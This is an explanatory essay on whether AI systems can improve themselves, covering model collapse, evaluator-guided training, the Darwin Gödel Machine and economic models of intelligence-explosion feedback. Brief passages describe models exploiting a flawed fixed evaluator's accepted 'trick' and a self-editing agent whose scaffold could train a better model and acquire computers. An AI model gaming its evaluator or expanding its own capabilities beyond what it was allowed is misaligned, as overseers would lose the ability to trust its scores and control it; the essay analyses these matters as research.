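The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing data cannot add information about the data's source. Information here means the average amount, in bits, by which knowing the data reduces uncertainty about the source. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to a model that writes its successor's training data. If the successor learns only from that data, it cannot have more information about the world than the old model had.

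Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and a model is right about it 90% of the time. The model then has about 0.53 bits of information about the bridge, out of a possible 1. It writes down its answer, and its successor misreads that answer 10% of the time. The successor is right if the answer and the reading are both correct or both wrong, which happens 82% of the time, so it has only about 0.32 bits. A successor that read perfectly would keep the 0.53 bits but could not add to them.

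The proof takes two steps. First, anyone who has the old model can produce the successor without observing the world again, so the two models together contain no more information about the world than the old one alone. Second, the successor alone cannot contain more than the two together, so it cannot contain more than the old model. Random choices during training do not change this, because they are independent of the world.

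Under the bound on a successor's complexity, each generation can be slightly more complex than the last. The data-processing inequality rules out any gain, but only in information about the world.

### How rare outcomes disappear

A model trained on its predecessor's output usually has less information than the predecessor, because its training data is only a finite sample of what the predecessor could have written. Suppose a model learns from ten bird sightings, nine of sparrows and one of a kingfisher, and then writes ten sightings at those frequencies. The chance that none of them is a kingfisher is 0.9^10, or about 35%. In that case the next model's training data contains no kingfishers, and no later model will produce one.

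If the kingfisher survives the first round, its share may rise to 20% or 30%, but the share keeps changing by chance until only one species is left. The sparrow is left in nine out of ten runs and the kingfisher in one out of ten.

Larger samples slow the overall loss. With a million records per generation, the chance that two randomly drawn records differ takes about 693,000 generations to halve. Rare items are much more fragile. A bird that appears once in a million records has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation and an 84% chance of vanishing within ten. (Real language models also write sentences that their training data did not contain, so a missing record is not always a lost fact.)

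### Zenil's theorem

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) uses these losses in a general argument that large language models (LLMs) cannot set off an intelligence explosion by training on their own output. Zenil uses α for the share of each generation's training data that is new data from the world. The rest comes from the latest model.

He first takes the case where α is zero, in which each generation trains on a finite sample of the previous one's output. The variety of the output falls on average until only a few kinds remain.

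He then lets α shrink towards zero over the generations. Let m be the model's average for some quantity, such as the length of a sentence, and M the true average. Training gives

next m = (1 − α)m + αM + error.

The term αM pulls the model back towards the truth. If α stays at 10%, the typical distance from the truth settles at about 2.3 times the error of a single generation, and at 1% it settles at about 7 times. If α is zero, nothing pulls the model back, and the distance grows to about 10 times a single error after 100 generations and 100 times after 10,000, until it reaches the limits of the possible values. Zenil argues that a group of models training on each other's output would also drift from the truth, only more slowly.

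These results depend on four assumptions: the model learns by imitating examples, model-generated examples go into the next training set unfiltered, those examples all come from the latest model, and the share of fresh outside data falls to zero. The second result also assumes that the random error stays the same size, which would not be true if each generation trained on more data than the last.

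Some real loops meet these conditions. Li and colleagues trained a judge model to infer from a conversation what a good reply should look like, and then to assess replies by that standard. They repeatedly retrained it using only its own earlier judgements. Each time, it accepted fewer of the same replies, until it rejected nearly all of them.

Most serious attempts at self-improvement do not meet the conditions, because they test outputs and discard the failures. Zenil defends the fourth premise by arguing that a self-improving system must eventually rely mainly on its own output. But a system that works without people can still observe the world, for example by running experiments, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not require the machine to stop making such observations.

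A system's output can also become less varied without the system becoming less capable. A chess program that stops considering bad moves plays less varied games and wins more of them. Zenil concludes that intelligence cannot grow in a closed loop, but his theorem covers only how closely the model's output matches its original source.

### Keeping the real data

Experiments had shown this kind of decay before Zenil's proof. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues on models trained repeatedly on synthetic data, meaning the output of other models. The models gradually lost information about the real data, starting with rare cases. Researchers call this model collapse. Because much new text on the internet now comes from AI, many people feared that future models would inevitably get worse.

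Later work found that much depends on whether the synthetic data replaces the original data or is added to it. Suppose each generation adds a new batch of the same size and trains on everything so far. The second batch is half of the data, so its error counts for half, the third batch's error counts for a third, and so on. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes 1.65. The typical error grows as the square root of this sum, so it never rises more than about 28% above that of a model trained on the original data alone.

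The share of real data still falls towards zero in this example. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) makes the same point about the published results, in which error grows without limit when new data replaces old data but not when data accumulates. So a vanishing share of real data does not by itself cause collapse. Zenil's result also requires that all the synthetic data come from the latest model.

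*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with the accumulation results, because the proof is about whether more data keeps helping, while those results are about whether errors grow from one generation to the next. *Model non-collapse* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on what "collapse" means. It studies the simple task of estimating how often each outcome in a set occurs, and finds that a model avoids collapse in all the accepted senses if every batch has a steady chance of including real samples.

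Keeping the original data can stop a model from getting worse, but does not make it better. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that the synthetic samples accumulated this way all derive from one fixed batch of real data. The paper studies a loop that also collects new real data at each step, and finds that the loop avoids collapse if the weight given to the new data is above a threshold.

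### What an evaluator adds

Li and colleagues explain why synthetic data often works well in practice despite the data-processing inequality. Successful systems use an evaluator, such as a proof checker or a suite of tests, to choose which outputs to learn from. If X is the world, Z the old model, Z′ its successor and S the evaluator's signal, then

I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z),

where I stands for information. The last term is what the signal adds to what the old model already knew.

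Random variation produces candidate solutions, and the evaluator selects among them. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a thousand attempts yield about ten correct solutions, and a successor trained on those ten may solve such problems far more often. Each verdict provides about 0.08 bits of information when 1% of attempts pass, one bit when half pass, and none when all pass or all fail, because the evaluator then has no basis for selecting some attempts over others.

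An evaluator can make mistakes and still be useful. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and a random 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 1% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are correct. A successor that reproduces this mixture is right half the time, and 99% of its accepted answers are correct. Now suppose instead that the evaluator's only mistake is to always accept one trick, which the model also uses 1% of the time. Half of the accepted answers are then tricks, and further rounds don't change that proportion. Li and colleagues likewise distinguish random errors, which tend to cancel out, from consistent ones, which build up.

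They also stress that the evaluator must not drift along with the model. However, a fixed evaluator that makes no new observations contains limited information. A million-bit evaluator, for example, can add at most a million bits to the models' information about the world, no matter how many generations use it. This limit does not apply to an evaluator that runs real experiments.

### AlphaZero

Without any information from outside, AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go better than any person. It started with the rules and an untrained neural network. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, using the network to decide which to explore. The search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. The network was then trained to pick the search's move immediately and to predict the winner, which the rules determined. This gave the next search better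 guesses to start from.

AlphaZero gained skill by computing consequences of the rules and storing the useful ones in its network. Neither Shannon's information theory, which includes the data-processing inequality, nor Kolmogorov complexity accounts for the time this computation takes. Finzi and colleagues point out that by either measure, mathematicians would learn almost nothing by proving theorems from axioms.

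The data-processing inequality therefore limits how much a closed loop can learn about the world, but not how well it can use the information it already has. It could produce new proofs and better algorithms, but not determine the mass of a new particle.

Zenil replies that AlphaZero succeeded because the rules of a game are a perfect evaluator, and that language, general reasoning and the physical world have no such evaluator. He expects a learned evaluator to degrade like the model it judges, and models to exploit a simple fixed one. Both happen, but he goes too far when he extends his impossibility results to every system without a perfect formal evaluator, because a system can still improve greatly with an evaluator that errs at random. He also writes that what matters is whether a proposed law or design survives a test whose result the model's own beliefs do not settle in advance. An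 imperfect laboratory experiment can meet that standard.

### Schaul's three conditions

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues that a closed system learning only through language could master any desired skill under three conditions. The system's internal feedback must be informative and stay in line with what an outside observer wants. Its experience must keep covering everything the observer cares about. It must also have enough capacity, including memory and computing power.

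His example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. It has a program that checks proofs and a list of theorems and conjectures, and it receives a reward for each new one it proves. The system also invents smaller statements, proves them and uses them in later proofs. It gradually becomes able to prove more of the list, and perhaps eventually the hypothesis itself.

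Outside mathematics, the feedback condition is much harder to meet. Schaul writes that no current method of training language models satisfies it. Predicting the next word rewards imitation of existing text, human ratings have to come from outside the system, and a model trained to imitate those ratings can be fooled. He suggests having the system play many narrow games with clear scores, because each score is easier to design than a single measure of everything. This approach still requires a way to decide which games are worth playing.

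Schaul concludes that if the first two conditions hold, only available resources limit improvement. This follows fairly directly because the conditions assume so much. Feedback that stayed correct at every level of ability would already solve much of the problem. "Any desired skill" must also exclude skills that depend on facts the system has never observed. Schaul sets the third condition aside by supposing that computing power may keep growing, but the added power would have to come from outside the system.

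### Models that check their own answers

A model that trains on its own judgements of its work receives no outside information, but it can still improve if it judges answers better than it produces them. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) uses this difference to explain how such training proceeds. Once the model produces answers as well as it can judge them, it cannot improve further unless its judgement improves too.

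In that paper's experiments, small models stopped improving on mathematics problems after repeated self-training. The models settled on particular responses, and the paper suggests this loss of variety may be why they stopped improving. A judge cannot select a better answer if the model always gives the same one.

Model size also matters. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares models that learn from their own verdicts with models that learn from correct ones. It uses models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, and logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. When the models could criticize and revise their answers over several rounds, those that learned from their own verdicts did worse, but the gap shrank with size and was fairly small for the largest model. It is unknown whether the gap shrinks further in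 larger models, and the best current systems are much larger.

The amount of training data in each round can determine whether a model keeps improving. *Spend Wisely* (2025) trained models on their own solutions to mathematics problems after a separate reward model had filtered them. With the same number of solutions in every round, performance rose at first and then fell. When the number doubled each round, performance mostly kept rising, though it sometimes declined after very long training. After ten doublings, a round needs 1,024 times as much data as the first round.

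Across the wider literature, Chen and colleagues similarly find that gains from self-improvement are largest with formal checkers and weakest when a model relies on its own assessment. They cite Huang and colleagues, who showed that without outside feedback, language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision improved fluency and style more than accuracy.

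### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko were early attempts at a program that extends itself. AM, from the 1970s, used rules of thumb to alter and combine ideas in elementary mathematics in search of interesting new ones. It rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers, but its rules became less useful as it moved away from the ideas they were written for. Lenat then built Eurisko, which could also change its rules of thumb.

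Hall considers these two programs the closest that early AI came to the kind of learning people wanted, but both eventually stopped making progress. He attributes this to the amount of search required. Suppose a program looks for new ideas by combining two old ones. With 100 ideas it has 4,950 pairs to try, and with 1,000 ideas it has 499,500. If the number of useful pairs grows more slowly than the total, each discovery takes longer than the one before.

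Hall found the same ceiling in genetic programming, which produces programs by mutation and selection. Because biological evolution did not stall, he infers that some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity increases. A modern language model may partly provide such a technique, since it has learned from a vast amount of human code which changes are likely to be useful. That knowledge came from outside the system, and it may help less with designs unlike any that people have written.

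### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with evolutionary search. They started with one coding agent, made up of a model and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Their system repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

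Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the researchers describe the cost of using the model as significant.

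They also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains tapered off quickly, which is evidence that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. A version that always built on the latest agent also did worse than the main run. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their parents, so a system that discarded every agent that scored below its parent would have missed the best one.

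Some of the measured gain came from selecting agents on the same tasks used to measure it. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark. The 50.0% score on SWE-bench may also be too high, because it comes from a subset of tasks that the system used to pick its best agents.

The improvements carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% and the evolved one scored 59.5%. The improvements carried over less well to other tasks. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

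The model's weights stayed frozen, and the agents could not alter the benchmarks, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains. Later systems have tried to improve the search. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides the search by how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task.

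### Frozen weights and capped scores

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) asks whether an agent with frozen weights must stop improving. Its first theorem shows that if every round raises a quality score between 0 and 1, the total gain cannot exceed the distance from the starting score to 1. An agent that starts at 0.2 can gain at most 0.8 in total, so its gain per round must shrink towards zero.

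That conclusion depends only on the score. It would hold just as well for an agent that retrained its weights, bought more computers or became a million times more capable. Suppose a test contains tasks of different lengths, half of which take an hour or less, two thirds two hours or less, four fifths four hours or less, and so on. If each generation can do tasks twice as long as the last one could, the results are:

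| Generation | Longest task it can complete | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 50% | |
| 2 | 2 hours | 67% | 17 points |
| 3 | 4 hours | 80% | 13 points |
| 4 | 8 hours | 89% | 9 points |
| 5 | 16 hours | 94% | 5 points |

A capped score can show diminishing returns even when an agent's ability doubles with every round of self-improvement. An uncapped score can make the opposite error, since the total number of problems a program has solved can rise forever without the program getting any better.

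Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended goal would have no maximum score, but they argue that an agent's ability must eventually level off, even if it improves for a long time. They assume that rewriting the scaffold can widen the set of changes an agent can reach without any change to the model, and that each frozen model has some highest quality that no scaffold it can construct will exceed. Since the second assumption already states that there is a ceiling, the result does not prove that one exists.

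The second assumption is also open to question. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that their agents write Python, which can express any computable process. A scaffold could therefore include code that trains a better model while the original weights stay frozen. Whether a particular model could write such code and obtain the computers to run it is a practical question. If it could, freezing its weights would not by itself limit the whole system.

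Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured diminishing returns. They gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems and scored every attempt by the share of tests it passed. For the stronger of two models, the average gain from one round to the next fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. But the average includes problems the agent had already solved, whose scores could not improve, and the unsolved ones were probably harder. The amount of code changed also declined over the course of real AI-assisted programming sessions, as it did in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools.

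The researchers had to correct their scoring program before they could use it, because in its first test it rejected 23 of 50 solutions known to be correct. A self-improving system that relied on such an evaluator would have learned to avoid many correct solutions.

Running more agents helped less than one might expect. The 30 agents were all built on models from one family, and on 23 of the 55 problems most of them failed, so a majority vote would have failed too. Choosing the best answer from a group can find good solutions sooner, but it cannot find one that no agent in the group could reach.

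Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Every agent would attempt the same problems many times. If the richer scaffolds solved problems that the simpler ones never solved, rewriting the scaffold would have extended what the fixed model can do. If they only solved the same problems sooner, rewriting the scaffold would have made the agent faster without enabling it to solve new problems.

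## Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

The coding agents that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested gained less each round, but they were no better at programming in the last round than in the first. A system that improves itself might get better at finding improvements while the remaining ones get harder to find. If the next improvement takes twice as much work, progress speeds up if the system can now do three times as much work as before, and slows down if it can do only one and a half times as much.

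### Returns on reinvested work

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses its intellectual work to make a larger, faster or better-designed AI, which can then do more work. Yudkowsky asks how much more work the new AI can do, and whether the returns diminish as the process repeats.

He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod further out, the neutron level rose and then levelled off, until k passed 1 and the level kept rising.

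At k = 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, when fission products decay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether the reaction grows, but how fast it grows also depends on the delay.

Yudkowsky describes three positions on the corresponding number for AI:

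- If k is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Many tasks need exponentially more computation for each equal gain in performance, so the return on w units of work might be only log w. In base 10, a million units of work would return 6. Reinvesting those 6 units would raise the return by less than 0.000003.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the exponential growth that the world economy already has, as one contributor among many.
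- If k is far above 1 and the returns arrive quickly, there is an intelligence explosion. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could do the equivalent.

Yudkowsky also supports the third position with evidence from evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more selection. He admits that this argument is greatly oversimplified. Even if it is right, changes that evolved easily may not be easy for engineers to find.

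The comparison with a reactor is misleading about ceilings, because a neutron disappears when it splits an atom, while an improved program can go on doing research at its new level for years. At k = 0.9, a single neutron starts a chain of about ten neutrons in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) before the chain dies out. In AI research, weak feedback may slow progress without ever stopping it.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

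Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to claiming that returns never fall below one for one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that Chalmers's example of Turing is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is not obvious that the machines he designed could design anything.

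These objections are right about the evidence, but they don't show that the thesis is false. Thorstad's own argument is about the burden of proof. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its growth will then accelerate until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. High growth rates would have to last through that whole range, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence.

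He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. AI researchers would face the same problem, because they would be searching for the same remaining discoveries.

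Thorstad adds that one slow component can hold back a whole process. If AI can speed up nine tenths of a computation without limit but not the rest, the whole computation becomes at most ten times as fast. He also cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He points out that computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent between 1972 and 2022 if intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip.

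The argument about performance depends heavily on the choice of measure. Chess ratings, for example, are designed so that every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, which makes a linear gain in rating an exponential gain in the odds. The feedback from AI progress to AI research also does not require each AI to become more intelligent. If better software does the same work with half the computation, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers.

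His strongest point is that discoveries get harder to make. But whether this slows progress depends on how fast the amount of research grows in response.

### A model of the two effects

Let S be the level of software, measured by how much work a given computer can do with it, and let E be the amount of research effort per year. A simple model is

growth rate of S = c × E^a × S^(−b),

where c is a constant. Doubling the research effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^a. Each doubling of S makes further progress harder and divides the growth rate by 2^b. If a fixed number of people do the research, growth slows down as S rises.

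Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets them run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to S and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(a−b). Growth speeds up if a is greater than b and slows down if a is smaller.

The ratio a/b is the returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency (S) doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Each doubling of yearly research effort multiplies the growth rate of S by 2^a, and each doubling of S divides that rate by 2^b, so S must double a/b times to offset one doubling of effort. When effort grows by a constant percentage each year, cumulative input doubles as often as yearly effort, so the same ratio applies to cumulative input.

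The table shows what happens when b is 1. Times are multiples of the time that the first doubling takes.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 | 273 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 11.7 | 28 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.2 |

If the first doubling took a year, a thousandfold improvement would take about 30 years with r = 0.7 and less than six with r = 1.2. A different value of b would change how quickly doubling times lengthen or shorten, but not which of the two happens.

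Thorstad argues that the effect of even slightly diminishing returns becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. In the model, this holds for very long runs. With slightly diminishing returns (r = 0.95), a hundred doublings take about 880 times as long as the first, compared with 100 times if r is 1. But ten doublings, which amount to roughly a thousandfold improvement, take only about 17% longer than with r = 1.

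An r below 1 slows growth without creating a ceiling, because diminishing returns set one only if the gains shrink fast enough. If r is 0.7 and time is divided into periods as long as the first doubling, S rises by 100% in the first period, 77% in the second, 63% in the third, 27% in the tenth and about 3% in the hundredth. The proportionality thesis fails because the gains keep shrinking, but S still eventually passes every level. It reaches about 54 times its starting level after ten periods, 40,000 times after a hundred and 77 million times after a thousand. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, by contrast, the gains halve with every generation, so the total gain levels off near 21%.

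### Where the model reaches infinity

With r = 1.2, capability in the model reaches infinity after about 7.7 times the length of the first doubling, because later doublings become so short that infinitely many fit into a finite time. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general condition. If a system's capability increases at a rate at least proportional to its own pth power, and p is greater than 1, it reaches infinity by a definite date. If p is 1 or less and the constant of proportionality stays bounded, it does not, though it may still grow forever. In the simple model, p is 1 + a − b.

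A fixed computer cannot do an infinite amount of work, so the model must fail before that date. If the first doubling took a year, the fiftieth would take about ten hours and the hundredth about 35 seconds, which is too short to train and test a new system.

Thorstad gives an example of the same kind of failure. A well-known model from 1960, fitted to the accelerating growth of the world's population, predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projects that it will level off at around eleven billion by 2100. The model described past growth well, but its formula left out whatever would later slow that growth.

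Thorstad also criticizes a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite in 18. The simple model gives the same three figures if r is about 1.78. In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement is design effort divided by "recalcitrance", his term for how hard further improvement is. He argues that recalcitrance might stay low because, among other reasons, the first computer emulation of a human brain would leave many quick improvements to make and an AI could learn from much larger collections of text. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason to think they would last long enough to produce superintelligence. Any argument that relies on r being above 1 today has the same weakness, since r may fall later.

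### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a model in which the strength of the feedback can change as AI improves. He measures capability by how far the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. A small increase in capability makes research more productive because better AI does more of the work, which Burtsev calls gain, but also less productive because fewer opportunities remain, which he calls hardening.

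His reproduction number is gain divided by hardening. Only the part of the gain that reaches the next system counts, because some AI-generated research fails its tests or never makes it into training. A small improvement leads to larger and larger ones if the reproduction number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1. When the whole gain gets through and both effects are constant, the reproduction number equals r.

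Rapid progress does not prove that the reproduction number is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, more staff and computers equally speed up AI's gains in research ability and the rate at which research gets harder, so a laboratory can progress quickly with a reproduction number of 0.5. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, because the effect is weak at first. Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating p from records of how fast capability grew at each level. But staff and computing power have grown along with capability, and that growth would have sped up progress even without feedback.

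Burtsev's model also includes a delay, because an improvement helps with research only after a laboratory has built it into a working system. The delay limits how fast the feedback can amplify an improvement. If the reproduction number is 2 and a development cycle takes half a year, the effect of a small improvement can at most double every half year, however much research the laboratory does. With a fixed delay, capability no longer reaches infinity in a finite time.

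He then supposes that the current approach to AI has a frontier, a level of capability that it can approach but not pass. Hardening grows without limit near the frontier. In his main example, it is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the frontier and 20 when 90% of the distance is behind. If the gain stays bounded, hardening must eventually exceed it, so amplification ends before the frontier. By then the system may already have improved enormously, as his scenarios show:

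| Gain | Years to get halfway to the frontier | Years to get 80% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but feedback still brings the 80% mark about 22 years earlier. With a gain of 15, both marks fall within five years, though the frontier is the same in every case.

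These are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the gains to produce different kinds of behaviour, and he says no direct estimates of them exist. He set the halfway point, which stands for AI with broad human-level competence, at 24 years to roughly match expert surveys. The frontier is also an assumption. Burtsev points out that a new architecture or scientific discovery could move it outwards and start another period of amplification, so his result doesn't establish a final ceiling. There would still be a ceiling if each discovery moved the frontier only half as far as the one before.

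The answer can also depend on which laboratories are counted as part of the system. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each improvement at one also leads to 0.5 improvements at the other. Neither could sustain amplification alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.2.

### Estimates of r

Estimates of r usually start from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Thorstad uses its figures on computer chips as a prime example of diminishing returns. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

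These figures imply that r was about 5. An 18-fold increase in research is about 4.2 doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. Research did get harder, so b was above zero, but each doubling of research still led to about five doublings of the number of transistors. So r can be far above 1 even when research productivity is falling.

This doesn't show that AI research will have such a high r. Chips did not design their successors, and software may run out of improvements sooner than chips did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r for AI by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This gives r if both rates have been steady.

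For software efficiency, they use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. For research effort, they cite estimates that the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They treat both as tripling every year, so their estimate of r is 1.

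The growth rates of software efficiency and research effort are both uncertain. Other estimates of the growth in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to 10-fold a year for all the software involved. If research effort triples every year, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. Measuring the growth of research effort properly would require knowing how the laboratories divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems, which they don't publish.

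### Whether the feedback can sustain itself today

In the simple model, AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. People still do much of the research, so the actual increase in effort is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient, and by how much research effort rises when capability does. If the product is greater than 1, AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds staff or computers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

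They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r = 1, the next doubling will take as long as the last only if research effort also doubles, so a gain of 4.5 points has to double research effort. That is about 15% more effort per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

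Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

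At 9% per point, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50%. If staff and computing power stopped growing, and b were 1 as before, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 1.35 times as long as the last. AI progress has not slowed this way because staff and computing power have both grown several-fold every year.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as very rough. The true figure may be lower than 9%, because they consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, and because it covers only the work that people do, while research also depends on computing power for experiments. On the other hand, 9% is an average over a year or more in which AI became much more useful. If the first 8 of the 16 points had made no difference to productivity, the last 8 would have added about 19% each, which is above the threshold. The calculation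 also combines figures for two different models, since the staff were reporting on Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

The threshold depends on r, so it is no more certain than the 9%. The table applies the same condition to each estimate of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming research effort triples every year.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | r | Extra research effort needed per point |
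|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (the largest training runs) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the estimate they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all software) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of software progress, 9% per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The finding that the feedback falls short therefore depends on which estimate is right, how well AI labour can replace people and experiments, and whether software would improve as fast without ever-larger training runs.

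Even if the condition held today, it might hold only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which would produce temporary growth spurts. If training used two processes that cost the same, and AI reduced the cost of one to almost nothing but could not improve the other, training would become at most twice as efficient. Thorstad's argument about slow components has the same form. Some components also have their own limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

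The acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could become very good at optimizing algorithms, where a test quickly shows whether a change works, without improving as much at tasks that are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near future than an acceleration across all abilities.

In an experiment by METR, which evaluates AI systems, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. This is good evidence that the agents soon ran out of improvements they could find, although their spending curve comes from a single run. The experiment kept the AI model fixed, so it doesn't show how many more improvements a better model would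 find.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have published several measurements of how much AI contributes to their own research. The ones below are all self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues collect them as indirect evidence about how strong the feedback is.

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a survey of its staff. People can misjudge how much AI helps them, and a controlled study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed them down. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported smaller gains, between 1.4-fold and twofold. Neither survey measures how much faster AI itself improves.

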